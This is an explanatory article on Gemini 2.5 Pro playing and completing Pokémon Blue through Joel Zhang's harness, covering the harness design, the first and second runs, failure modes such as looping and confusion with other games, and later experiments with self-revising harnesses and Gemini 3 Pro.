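# Gemini Plays Pokémon: how Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in Joel Zhang's 2025 stream

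## The stream and the software that let Gemini play

Gemini Plays Pokémon is a Twitch stream in which Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro plays Pokémon with no person at the controls. Joel Zhang, a software engineer, began it on 28 March 2025 with Pokémon Blue, a 1996 game for Nintendo's Game Boy handheld. The model finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours. It played through a harness (also called scaffolding), a program Zhang built that gives the model a description of the game, stores its notes, and converts its written answers into button presses.

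### What the game asks of a player

In Pokémon Blue, the player sees a small figure from above and moves it one tile at a time through towns, caves and numbered roads. The player catches creatures called Pokémon and fights turn-based battles with a team of up to six. Beating each of the eight gym leaders, who are in different towns, earns a badge. With all eight badges, the player can cross a cave called Victory Road and challenge the Elite Four, four trainers fought in a row. The player then completes the game by beating the Champion. Almost nothing in the game is timed, so a player that needs many seconds for each decision can still play.

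Battles are the easier part for a language model. Julian Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, judged that both Gemini and its rival Claude handled them well, and that both got lost and distracted almost everywhere else. There is plenty to get lost in. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, lists many of the obstacles:

- Some roads stay closed until a Pokémon on the team knows a particular "hidden move". To use Cut, for instance, the player must obtain the item that teaches it, catch a Pokémon able to learn it, put that Pokémon on the team and teach it the move.
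- The Rocket Hideout has floor tiles that send the player sliding in a fixed direction, and a lift that works only with a key dropped by one particular opponent.
- In an eleven-storey office building, a single hidden card opens the locked doors.
- The Safari Zone, which the player has to search to gain two of the hidden moves, charges an entry fee and ends each visit after 500 steps.
- In Victory Road the player must push boulders onto switches.

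### Why a language model needs a harness

A language model takes in text and images and returns text. It cannot press a button, and it retains nothing from one request to the next. The surrounding system must therefore include everything the model needs to know about the past in every new request, as Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) explain in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*. The instructions, history and current observations in a request make up the model's context. In a game that takes tens of thousands of decisions, a program must assemble this context tens of thousands of times.

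The other difficulty is interpreting the screen. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, said the first question for a language model in a game is "What do these pixels mean?" Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well on tests with real-world images, but Google found that it struggled to use the raw Game Boy screen. Other models had the same trouble. A friend of Bradshaw who tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI found that, without a refined harness, all of them struggled to leave the bedroom where the game begins.

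### Zhang and the Claude stream

The idea for the stream came from Claude, a model made by Google's rival Anthropic. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* recounts that Anthropic used Pokémon Red, which is nearly identical to Blue, to show off Claude in February 2025. A Twitch stream called Claude Plays Pokémon followed the attempt live. Anthropic employee David Hershey had started the project on the side. He told Engadget in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted somewhere to watch how Claude handles very long tasks.

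Zhang (2025) introduced himself on the stream's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, as a 30-year-old software engineer "unaffiliated with Google". He thought Claude's framework had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. He picked Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he played.

Zhang did not work for Google in 2025, but it is not established whether Google helped him or who paid for the model calls during the first run. Bradshaw had read nothing to suggest that Google was giving Zhang usage credits, and thought it likely that he was spending substantial sums of his own. But people in the stream's chat told Bradshaw that Google had emailed Zhang at one point and may have helped with credits or with the cap on how many requests he could send. A year later, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) thanked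 Google DeepMind for its support in *Continual Harness*, a paper on harnesses that a model can improve for itself. Zhang was joint first author, listed under the ARISE Foundation, and one of his co-authors was from Google DeepMind.

### One turn of the game

The game runs in mGBA, an emulator that imitates the Game Boy's hardware on an ordinary computer. Zhang's code connects to mGBA through a socket, a two-way data link between programs. It uses this link to take screenshots, send button presses, and read facts about the game, called RAM data, from the emulated console's memory.

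Each turn starts with a screenshot and RAM data on the player's position, the state of the team and the current map. The harness draws a grid over the screenshot to help the model match what it sees to coordinates, then sends the picture and the text to Gemini. Gemini decides whether to answer directly or call a specialised helper, which The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* took as a sign that the model can at least tell a routine situation from a complicated one. The harness then extracts the button presses from the reply, carries them out in the emulator, waits for the game to update, and begins again with a new screenshot.

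Google counts each such decision as one action, however many button presses it contains. A single tap of the A button is one action, and so is a ten-tile walk if the model orders it all at once. Comparing action counts across projects can be misleading because other developers count differently. Karten and colleagues, for example, count every button press in their 2026 tests, so a list of three presses counts as three. Google advised reading any action count together with the time or money the run took.

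### What the model receives

Zhang kept adding to the harness during the first run; what follows is the finished version.

Every context begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. In it, Zhang told Gemini that it was playing Pokémon Blue, that its goal was to beat the game, and that it should explore. He also explained the conventions for describing the screen in text and gave a few general tips. The RAM data is a selection of facts, most of which a human player would read off the screen or look up in the game's menus. Google describes it as enough information to play the game.

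The most important piece of information is the explored map, an XML text file that covers only the parts of the world the player has already seen. Unseen tiles stay blank, which video games call "fog of war". When the player explores a tile, the harness automatically records the tile and its type, which it reads from RAM. Types include ground, water, grass, bushes that Cut can remove, and spinners that send the player sliding. The harness also labels doors, stairs and other exits to different maps. It counts the visits to each tile, so the model can tell places it has visited many times from places it has never entered. Viewers of the stream saw a picture of this map above the game, but Gemini received only the text.

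Zhang said that whether this counts as cheating is subjective, but that he didn't think it did. He argued that people build mental maps while they play, "something current LLMs can't do independently yet", and that the explored map makes up for this. The argument is persuasive as far as memory is concerned, because the map shows only places the player has been near, without routes or secrets, and a patient person could draw much the same map on squared paper.

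Zhang's defence of the map mainly addresses memory and is less complete on sight. A person looking at the Game Boy's screen, 160 pixels by 144, easily recognises a house, a fence, a ledge and a doorway, and knows which of them will stop a walking figure. Briefly's *Why Google Gemini's Pokemon success isn't all it's cracked up to be* quotes the observation that a person easily recognises a building and sees that it can't be walked through, while Claude finds this hard. Hershey, in an interview quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can’t beat Pokémon*, described Claude trying to walk into walls "all the time". Zhang's map spares Gemini much of this work because the harness reads each tile's type from the console's memory. The map therefore stands in for two human abilities, remembering a place and seeing what is in it. A test described with the later experiments, in which Zhang removed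 the images altogether, showed how little Gemini relied on them.

In 2026, Karten and colleagues made the argument about sight themselves, for a different test environment with a simpler text map of the tiles on and just around the screen. They wrote that the map there compensates for weak spatial reasoning and gives away no knowledge of the game. Things have also changed since Zhang's "yet". In *I replicated the vision only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze reports that Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a demonstration of it playing Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from the screen alone. But qingze cautions, citing a study of nine open-source Pokémon harnesses, that some harnesses that claim to work from the screen alone read coordinates out of RAM every turn.

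### What the harness remembers

The explored map is a memory of places. For everything else the harness keeps a written history and a set of goals.

The history is a record of the model's actions. Every 100 turns the harness replaces the detailed record with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compresses the accumulated summaries again. At turn 2,350, Gemini would have roughly its last 50 actions in detail, summaries of the 300 turns before those, and a much shorter account of the first 2,000. Losing the older detail is tolerable in this game because Gemini needs to know which badges it has won, but not the path it took to win them.

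Zhang said he kept the history short to save money, since providers charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. A short history also seemed to help the model plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro can accept over a million tokens at once, but Google noted that as the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Google called this evidence anecdotal.

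Gemini also maintains primary, secondary and tertiary goals, along with entries for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition, all of which it can rewrite at any time. A task such as acquiring Cut can last through several rounds of summarising, and writing it down as a goal keeps it in the context after the conversation that prompted it has gone. Mistakes can persist in the same way. If Gemini writes a false belief into its goals and the next summary repeats it, that belief appears in the context on every turn. Google calls this failure "context poisoning" and says it can take a very long time to undo.

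### Extra reasoning from other instances of Gemini

The remaining parts of the harness are further copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, each instructed to do a narrower job. They add reasoning rather than facts or storage.

Guidance Gemini is a critic that reviews the player's recent actions every 25 turns, points out hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in the game) and suggests what to do next. The stream showed these suggestions under the name "Walkthrough", which led some viewers to suspect that Zhang was feeding in a published guide. Zhang says he considered using an outside walkthrough early on but ruled it out as unfair, and that the critic's advice came from what Gemini had learned about the game in training. That advice was often incomplete or wrong. The critic takes a fresh look at the player's actions but has no independent knowledge of the game, and Google names it as one source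 of the false ideas on which the player sometimes became fixated.

The pathfinder plans routes. Its prompt asks Gemini to simulate a search algorithm in its own reasoning, tile by tile, and then check the resulting path against the map. Zhang mentioned breadth-first search as an example but left the choice of method to the model. Breadth-first search lists every tile one step from the player, then every tile two steps away, and continues until it reaches the destination. The trail back to the start is then a shortest path. Ordinary code would do this instantly and without error, but the pathfinder doesn't run any. According to Google, it often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens, and it found routes of up to 50 actions, or 150 in extreme cases. A commenter on Bradshaw's post said Gemini could not use the tool to enter unexplored tiles, so it had to explore without the pathfinder.

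The boulder puzzle strategist does similar work for the puzzles in Victory Road. These resemble Sokoban, a game in which the player can push crates but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The prompt describes how boulders move, what counts as a solution and how to write one down. The instance then reasons through sequences of pushes until it finds one that works. Zhang added this helper only after Gemini had reached Victory Road.

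Karten and colleagues call the helpers "hand-authored specialists", but Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the text of both prompts. Both accounts can be true if Zhang decided which helpers should exist and Gemini did much of the wording. Deciding which helpers should exist seems to me the larger contribution.

### An example turn

The turn below is an invented illustration, with the format much simplified. Columns count from the left and rows from the top.

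| Part of the context | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| RAM data | Player at column 10, row 6, facing right; three Pokémon, all healthy |
| Explored map | (11, 6) wall; (10, 5) ground, 2 visits; (11, 5) ground, 0 visits; (12, 5) ground, 0 visits; nothing recorded past column 12 |
| Recent history | Last action: Right. Position did not change |
| Primary goal | Win the next badge |
| Secondary goal | Reach the town to the east |
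| Tertiary goal | Catch a Pokémon that can learn Cut |

Gemini might reason that a wall explains the failed step, that the row above is open and unvisited, and that it leads the right way. It returns one action made up of three presses: Up, Right, Right. If each press moves the player one tile, the next reading of the RAM data puts the player at column 12, row 5. The harness raises the visit counts along the way and adds any new tiles that come into view. If the reading gave column 11 instead, it would show that something, perhaps a passer-by, had blocked the last step. If the town lay on the far side of a maze that the player had already explored, Gemini could pass the destination to the pathfinder and receive the whole route.

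Reconstructing a real turn exactly would require Zhang's code and prompts. In April 2025 Bradshaw could find no public release of the harness, although Hershey had published a stripped-down version of the one for Claude. It is unclear whether Zhang released his later. In 2026 Peleg Pelc and colleagues diagrammed what Gemini received on each turn, working from Google's prose description, whereas they had code for two other systems in the same paper. They left a gap at Guidance Gemini because, they noted, the description did not specify which history of actions this critic receives. According to Zhang's About page, it receives the last 100 actions.

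## The first run, March to May 2025

Zhang began streaming before the harness was finished. His Twitch bio, quoted in Dexerto's *Google Gemini AI is being trained by playing Pokemon*, called the setup an "early prototype" and warned viewers to expect offline periods and possibly full resets. Google says the run was meant to stream the development of a harness that could play the whole game and, in particular, to find the minimum translation from picture to text that Gemini needed. So when Gemini got stuck, Zhang could watch, diagnose the problem and change the software while the game went on.

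### From Squirtle to the Hall of Fame

Gemini chose Squirtle, a water-type Pokémon, as its starter. It spent much of the early game getting hidden moves. To get Cut, it completed the errand on a ship called the S.S. Anne, worked out which Pokémon could learn the move, and caught a Bellsprout, which it named Choppy. Flash took longer. Gemini had to catch ten Pokémon, walk back to find the aide who gives out the item for Flash, catch a Pikachu (Zap) in a forest near the start of the game, and swap Zap into the team at a storage computer. Google attributes both sequences to this run. They are fair evidence of persistence, since each took many decisions while the harness kept replacing the detailed history with summaries.

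In April Gemini reached the Rocket Hideout, where it struggled badly with a maze of spinner tiles on floor B3F. Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April, 17 days into the run, and Gemini used it to solve the maze. Before then, Gemini had played for roughly 400 hours, about half the eventual total, without any route-planning helper.

Gemini had earned its fifth badge by 18 April. TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch to be the first* reproduces a post from that day by Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google's AI Studio product, and gives the time as 500 hours, though the chart with the post showed about 485. The next day, Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* put the run at about 68,000 actions.

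Gemini needed 17 attempts to get both hidden moves from the Safari Zone. At 500 of the game's currency per visit, the entry fees come to 8,500. One attempt failed because Gemini's bag was too full to accept an item it needed. Later it reached Cinnabar Island, home of the seventh gym, by sailing south from Pallet Town, where the game begins. This route avoids the Seafoam Islands, an optional cave system that Google considers probably the hardest dungeon in the game.

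When TechRadar's article appeared, Gemini had all eight badges and was in Victory Road. It solved two of the four boulder puzzles there unaided but slowed down badly on the other two. It got through after Zhang added the boulder puzzle strategist. On 2 May it beat the Champion and entered the Hall of Fame, the game's record of winning teams.

### Hours and actions

Google gives the length of the run as 813 hours, and Bradshaw later gave 816. Neither explains the difference. The 35 days from 28 March to 2 May contain 840 hours, so Gemini was playing about 97 per cent of the time. The exact start and finish times could change the 840 hours by up to a day either way, so that share is approximate, but the stream hardly ever stopped.

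The reported totals of "over 106,000" and about 106,500 actions may both be too low. Zhang told Bradshaw that the timer and the action counter were not running for roughly the first 48 hours. He corrected the timer but not the counter, because he did not know exactly how many actions it had missed. At the run's average pace, 48 hours is about 6,000 to 7,000 actions, so the real total is nearer 113,000 unless Zhang corrected the counter later.

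A person needs about 26 hours to finish the main story of Pokémon Blue, according to the How Long to Beat figure in PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*. Gemini took 31 times as long, partly because it thought slowly. It averaged about one action every 27 seconds, a rate that would allow only about 3,400 actions in 26 hours. The rest of the extra time went to wandering, and Bradshaw, who watched both Gemini and Claude, wrote of "mostly wasted, confused thinking steps".

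### What Zhang changed on the way

No complete log of the developer interventions is public. The table gathers the main ones on record.

| Change | When | What it applied to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stay on floor B3F and solve the maze | Rocket Hideout, April | One maze | Bradshaw |
| Pathfinder | 14 April | Any explored area | Bradshaw |
| Message that Gemini must talk to a certain opponent twice | Rocket Hideout | One conversation | *Gemini Plays Pokemon* |
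| Prompt edit discouraging route plans that cross several floors | By 19 April | Whole game | Bradshaw |
| Changes to the information and labels Gemini received | April | Whole game | Bradshaw |
| Limits on the use of escape items; corrections of glitches | Undated | Whole game | The Decoder |
| Boulder puzzle strategist | Victory Road | Boulder puzzles | Google |

The message about talking twice is the only hint Zhang admits giving. The opponent, a Rocket Grunt, carries the Lift Key, and in Blue the player must beat him and then talk to him again to get it. Zhang calls this a bug, which the later version Pokémon Yellow fixed. In April, he wrote on his About page that he gave no specific hints and that this message was the only thing that came "even close" to one. In the version archived in June, after the run, he went slightly further and called it "the only exception".

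After the win, Bradshaw listed Zhang's detailed prompting among the keys to it, along with the labelling of map tiles and the specialised helpers. His example was a reminder to use Surf, the hidden move for crossing water, whenever a long route has water in the middle. This doesn't contradict Zhang, because anyone who knows the rules could give that advice without knowing the way to anywhere, and it applies on many maps. The same is true of the edit about routes across several floors, which Zhang said he made because he noticed the plans were leading to hallucinations.

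The B3F instruction is harder to reconcile with Zhang's page, which ruled out "direct instructions for particular challenges", because it told the model to stay on a named floor and solve the maze there. The instruction contained no part of the route, and Gemini rejected it and left the floor. If a specific hint means a piece of the solution, the Lift Key message is the only one on record and Zhang's statement is correct, but if any instruction about a particular place counts, he missed at least one.

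I think Zhang helped Gemini more with tools than with the hints people argued over. The pathfinder and the boulder puzzle strategist contained no answers, but Zhang added each one where Gemini was failing, after seeing what kind of reasoning was needed there. A player alone with the game has to notice that the current approach isn't working and think of a different one. Zhang did much of that for Gemini in the maze and at the boulders.

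### How Gemini got stuck

Google's account of the model's failures combines several runs, often without identifying which run an episode comes from. It includes a loss to the gym leader Misty in a run that began with Charmander, which this one did not. The episodes below show how Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to fail in Zhang's harness, but some may come from other runs.

Gemini's best-known failure was looking for an item that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. In Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the 2004 remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants a special item called TEA instead. Gemini had learned about both versions in training and mixed them up. Several times it tried to find the TEA or hand it over, spending "many, many hours" on this by Google's account. PC Gamer places this in the first run. Google doesn't say which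 run it was, but PC Gamer is probably right, because Zhang wrote the prompt for the second run partly to prevent this kind of confusion.

A mistake like this lasts because of context poisoning. Once the goals and summaries repeat the mistake, they largely override the model's general knowledge of how games work. In one example from Google, Gemini planned to walk into a house and out again in the hope that a guard would move. In another case, Gemini adopted what Google calls the "black-out" strategy. It let its whole team faint instead of finding its way out of an area, because the game then returns the player to the last place of healing, though it also takes half the player's money.

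Some mazes and puzzles defeated Gemini because of their shape. The goal is in plain view and seems close, but the only way to reach it starts by leading away from it. Google calls this a "topological trap" and names three:

- On B3F of the Rocket Hideout, an item and the correct staircase are both to the south, and the player can reach them only by the long way round.
- Route 13, a maze of fences, has a single way through, a narrow passage along the top.
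- On the third floor of Victory Road, the player must push a boulder from the upper right all the way to a switch in the upper left, ignoring the ladders, exits and other boulders to the south.

A player who decides a few steps at a time, and prefers steps towards the goal, will keep returning to the same dead end. Google found that Gemini could often solve such a puzzle when it had to produce the whole solution at once, provided the context wasn't too long. The pathfinder solved the B3F maze on its first attempt. This suggests that the model was capable of the reasoning but wasn't doing it when it played turn by turn. It also explains why Zhang's two helpers helped so much, since he introduced both at places on this list.

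"Agent panic" got more press than any of Gemini's other behaviours. When the team was low on health, or on power points (which limit how often a Pokémon can use each move), Gemini repeatedly mentioned the need to heal or escape in its written reasoning. Google observed that its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time. It would stop using the pathfinder for stretches, even though it needed a planned route out. Viewers in the Twitch chat learned to recognise these episodes.

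PC Gamer objected to the word "panic", arguing that the model has no emotions and may just be imitating patterns in its training data. Google put the word in quotation marks and wrote that the model "simulates" the state. Google reports that people watching noticed a correlation between low health and worse reasoning, but it gives no measurement. Low health may have made Gemini reason worse, or both may have come from being deep inside long dungeons, where teams usually run low and navigation is difficult anyway. PC Gamer goes further than the evidence when it says that panic and the TEA were why the run took 813 hours, since Google doesn't estimate how much time either added.

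### Getting off Cycling Road

Google's most striking example of good reasoning comes from Cycling Road, a slope that keeps pulling the player south unless something is in the way. Two of its tiles have obstacles on every side except the north. A player on an ordinary Game Boy can get out of them by pressing buttons quickly. Zhang's harness puts a delay between presses, so when Gemini landed on one of these tiles, it could not move fast enough to climb out. It tried walking, then an Escape Rope (an item that takes the player out of a cave), then Dig, a move with the same effect, but none of these works there. After four hours it escaped using Fly, a hidden move that carries the player to any town already visited.

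Google argues that Gemini can't have learned this from training data, because the trap doesn't exist in the normal game. The situation was certainly new, but any guide to the game explains that Fly takes you from one town to another. Gemini added the idea of using it to escape. I would call that real problem solving, though it was slow, since four hours is more than 500 actions at the first run's average pace. Google doesn't say in which run it happened.

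In a smaller example, also from an unnamed run, Gemini tried to catch Abra, a Pokémon that usually teleports away before the player can catch it. Gemini planned to paralyse it first with Pikachu's Thunder Wave, because paralysis makes escape less likely and capture easier. The plan worked after several attempts.

The two boulder puzzles that Gemini solved without a helper are better evidence about the first run alone than either of these, because they clearly belong to that run and show what the model could do before Zhang stepped in. Zhang's description of the helper supports this reading. He wrote that Gemini could occasionally succeed without it and that the helper made success more reliable.

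### One run on changing software

The run established that Gemini 2.5 Pro could finish Pokémon Blue with a harness that Zhang was free to improve, which was not certain in March 2025. It did not establish how much of the credit belongs to the model. Measuring how much the pathfinder helped would require knowing how long Gemini would have spent on B3F without it. Gemini might have solved the last two boulder puzzles alone in another day, or it might never have solved them.

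Luck makes this worse. A full bag in the Safari Zone can waste an entire visit, and Bradshaw noted that the time Claude took to leave Mt. Moon, an early cave, varied widely between attempts. He thought a rigorous benchmark would need at least ten complete playthroughs, which would have taken perhaps a year at the speeds of spring 2025.

Zhang replied to the charge of cheating that Claude's harness had gone through similar refinements before Claude's stream began, and that with Gemini the public was watching the process live. He has a point about openness, but because the harness changed during the run, the run couldn't show whether one version could handle the whole game. Gemini played the early towns without the pathfinder and most of the game without the boulder puzzle strategist. It had never played the opening with the finished harness, and a change that helped in Victory Road could in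 principle have done harm in Mt. Moon.

Zhang left the stream running after the win, and Gemini wandered back into Mt. Moon and got lost. Bradshaw thought the explored map was partly to blame, because Gemini had already seen the whole cave and the map no longer had blank areas to guide it in the right direction.

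## Repeat runs and tests that changed the model or the software

On 17 May 2025 Zhang started Pokémon Blue again, using the finished harness from the beginning of the game. He abandoned that attempt on 22 May and restarted, because Claude Plays Pokémon was relaunching that day with a new model, Claude 4, and viewers had asked to watch both games from the same starting point. The 22 May restart is the second run.

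### The second run

Zhang wrote on *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that he would leave this run alone unless a limitation of the system left Gemini truly stuck, and that he might wait weeks before deciding this had happened. Even then, he would fix the problem and start the game over. He never had to do this. Google, which calls the run fully autonomous, reports that Gemini finished in 406.5 hours.

| | First run | Second run |
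|---|---|---|
| Hours | 813 | 406.5 |
| Actions | About 106,500 | 36,801 |
| Average time per action | About 27 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| Attempts to get both Safari Zone moves | 17 | 5 |
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental 03-25 | Preview 05-06 |
| Harness | Changed along the way | Fixed |

The hours halved, but the number of actions fell by about 65 per cent, or 67 per cent if the first run's true total was nearer 113,000, so the average action took almost 50 per cent longer. The newer version of the model may have reasoned for longer before answering. The pathfinder may also account for some of the increase, since one slow call to it can replace many quick decisions, and in the first run Gemini had no pathfinder until about halfway through.

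In the second run, Gemini also went through the Seafoam Islands, which it had avoided in the first. The player has to push boulders through holes from floor to floor there, so that they land in the water and block currents too fast to cross. Keeping track of the boulders requires remembering five maps at once.

The ending went less smoothly. Gemini needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, with a team that wasn't as far above the level the game expects as the first run's team had been. After defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back to the Elite Four. It tried to restore health with Full Heal, an item that only cures conditions such as poison and sleep. In one attempt, Gemini lost when the Champion had only one Pokémon left, because it didn't use its items to revive its only strong fighter.

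### Why the second run was faster

The finished harness is the obvious explanation, but Zhang also used a newer model and changed the prompt. According to Google, the second run's prompt told Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. This was meant to prevent mistakes like the search for the TEA and test the model's reasoning more cleanly. Google thinks it partly worked, because Gemini avoided several confusions with other Pokémon games. Google also suspects that the instruction hurt "in a few critical places", which it doesn't name. The Full Heal mistake may be one of them, since Gemini describes the item correctly when asked directly, although the instruction, as Google describes it, covered events and places rather than what items do.

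Zhang was most likely comparing the 22 May restart with the abandoned attempt of 17 May when he wrote on his page that there were "no changes to prompts or tooling". The sentence comes in his explanation of the reset, shortly after he calls the new run identical to the abandoned one apart from minor harness improvements. If that reading is right, his account is consistent with Google's, and the prompt did change between the first run and the second.

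Prompt wording can matter a good deal in this game. For example, *Research Notes*, an independent account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, reports that marking visited tiles on Claude's screen did little to push it towards new ground. When the experimenter added advice to the system prompt about using the marks for a "depth-first search" (follow one path to its end, then back up and try the next), Claude made a credible attempt at a forest maze, although it gave up just short of the exit.

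With one run on each side, luck is also a possible cause. These two totals are not enough to tell how much of the reduction came from the model, the harness, the prompt or easier random encounters.

The second run showed that one unchanged version of the harness could take Gemini through the entire game, which the first run had left open. But Zhang had built parts of that harness for places where Gemini had already got stuck in the same game. Gemini still had to play the game itself, but the harness suited that game unusually well.

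### A weaker model, and no images

Google also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller, faster and cheaper model, in the same harness. These runs all began with the Pokémon Charmander, so they exclude the first run, which began with Squirtle. Flash made each decision much faster but needed more decisions to reach the same point, so Google measured progress in hours. Google found that changing the model had a strong effect. Flash could not plan routes as long as Pro's and often failed to find simpler routes.

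This is better evidence about the model than the two full runs, because the software stayed the same. It shows that the harness could not get every model through the game at the same pace, but not which of the model's jobs mattered most. The helpers also run on Gemini, and Flash's trouble with routes suggests that they were switched to Flash along with the player. If so, the weaker model made navigation, criticism and play worse all at once.

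In another test, Zhang changed only the information Gemini received, removing every image from the context for one part of the game and leaving the text. Gemini played roughly as well as before, and Google concluded that most of its performance did not depend on seeing the screen. Google gives no measurements and doesn't identify the part of the game, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed, and the result might have been different in a section full of visual puzzles. Still, the result is what one would expect, because the harness already described walls, water and doors in text.

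### Letting the model build its own tools

After the Pokémon Blue run, Zhang stopped writing the specialised helpers himself. He gave Gemini general tools for creating helpers by writing their instructions and for running code, along with a notepad it could edit. Google had already called it plausible that Gemini 2.5 Pro could create its own helpers.

Karten and colleagues, including Zhang and the Google DeepMind researcher Kiran Vodrahalli, report that Gemini later beat the Elite Four in Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, on hard mode in August 2025. In November, it completed Pokémon Crystal, a game from 2000 set in a different region. They report that it did so without losing a battle, though the body of the paper limits this claim to end-game battles.

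In Yellow Legacy, Gemini made roughly twenty tries at the Elite Four before the winning attempt. It reached the Champion four times and won on the fourth. Over more than 22,000 turns, it kept rewriting the instructions for a helper that chose its moves in battle. The early version was a long chain of survival checks. Gemini threw most of that out, rebuilt the instructions around the screen text, and finally split them into a main helper with five narrower checks beneath it. The repeated losses make it hard to tell how much each revision helped, but Gemini was doing work that Zhang had done during the first run.

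Such work can also go badly wrong. On 29 August Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant and wrote a tool to move through the list of destinations. To run the tool, it had to enter "tool" in the list of buttons to press, but it entered "Down" instead. The harness pressed Down without running the tool, and Gemini recorded that the tool was working. It sent the same instruction 842 times. The loop lasted 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, and ended only when the list returned to the town where Gemini was standing. Gemini then worked out that the Power Plant was not on the list, so it walked instead.

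For part of that time, Gemini wrote assessments of its assumptions and noted the danger of confirmation bias. This had no effect because Gemini never checked its one false assumption, that the tool was running.

The later completions extend the result to more games, but Zhang was still involved in the process. Karten and colleagues describe the harness in these games as a mixture of human design and the agent's own revisions, and write that a person had to repair recurring faults between runs.

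### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Late in 2025 Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro through Pokémon Crystal on stream, starting both with the same harness, and wrote up the result in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the Elite Four, the Champion and a hidden final opponent called Red, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges.

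The size of Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on the measure. Karten and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro needed roughly half the turns and about 60 per cent fewer tokens to reach comparable early milestones. Quantum Zeitgeist reports a far larger gap, with 17 days and 1.88 billion tokens for Gemini 3 Pro against 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro never finished that run, so its figures are a projection of what it would have needed. The early milestones are the safer comparison because both models reached them. Days are a poor measure in any case. In a Hacker News discussion of the post, started by alphabetting, a reader quotes Zhang as saying that Gemini 3 Pro was often overloaded and had long periods of downtime, much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

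The date of the win is also slightly uncertain. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, as Willison (2025) recorded that day, so a 17-day race that began after the release would have ended in December. Karten and colleagues date the win to November.

The gap between the models was widest at a lighthouse with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro at first avoided the pits as dangerous. After running out of safer ideas, it stepped into one and found that falling was the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get its next recorded badge, the Fog Badge. This resembles the topological traps where Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in Blue.

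Images mattered more in this race than in Zhang's earlier test. In the eighth gym, the RAM data did not show which boulders had already fallen. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Gemini 3 Pro saw this in the screenshot and got out of a loop. It also used the on-screen health bar to estimate opponents' health, which the harness did not supply as text. The finding that Gemini could play without images therefore comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro in one part of Blue and does not apply to every later model.

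The harness did not allow the long button sequences needed to rename a Pokémon, so Gemini 3 Pro also wrote a tool called press_sequence that sent them through another route. Such additions complicate the comparison a little. The two models began with identical software, but each then added to it, and by the later stages Gemini 3 Pro was using a harness it had partly built itself. That could reasonably count as part of the model's ability. The comparison still rests on a single race, in which Gemini 3 Pro made familiar mistakes, such as spending hours pressing left and right on a radio that needed up and down.

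### Replacing the developer with a program

Karten and colleagues then tested whether software could take over watching the game and improving the harness. They used Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald (a 2004 Game Boy Advance game) and three sizes of Gemini 3 model, with at least three runs in each condition. The runs covered each game up to the third gym, and the main measure was how many button presses each milestone took.

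They compared three kinds of harness:

- The minimal harness provided a screenshot, a text map of the tiles on and just around the screen, the buttons and a general prompt.
- The self-revising harness, called Continual Harness, began with the same things. At regular intervals another instance of the same model read the recent history, looked for failures such as walking in circles, and edited the prompt, helpers, reusable routines and notes. The game carried on from where it was.
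- The hand-built harness came with specialised helpers, ordinary code for finding routes, a damage calculator, a chart of which types of Pokémon beat which, and a list of objectives. It drew on Zhang's work and on the PokéAgent Challenge, a Pokémon competition for AI systems.

In both games, the self-revising harness needed substantially fewer button presses than the minimal one and closed most of the gap to the hand-built version. Much of the reduction came from better navigation. Routes from its best route-finding routine were at first nearly 50% longer than ideal, but soon less than 10% longer. The remaining gap came mainly from gyms, which involve a lot of dialogue, and from battle strategy.

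The results on Emerald also include what the model calls cost. The figures below are medians, with progress as a share of 31 milestones.

| Gemini 3 model | Minimal harness | Self-revising harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130, starting from scratch |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting with tools from an earlier run |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% for a similar or higher cost |

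The extra software mostly saved money for Pro, which got nearly all the way to the third gym without it. Flash gained little, and its results varied widely from run to run. Flash-Lite did worse with the self-revising harness than without it. Writing and using helpers is itself demanding, and a model that does it badly has to deal with bad tools as well as the game.

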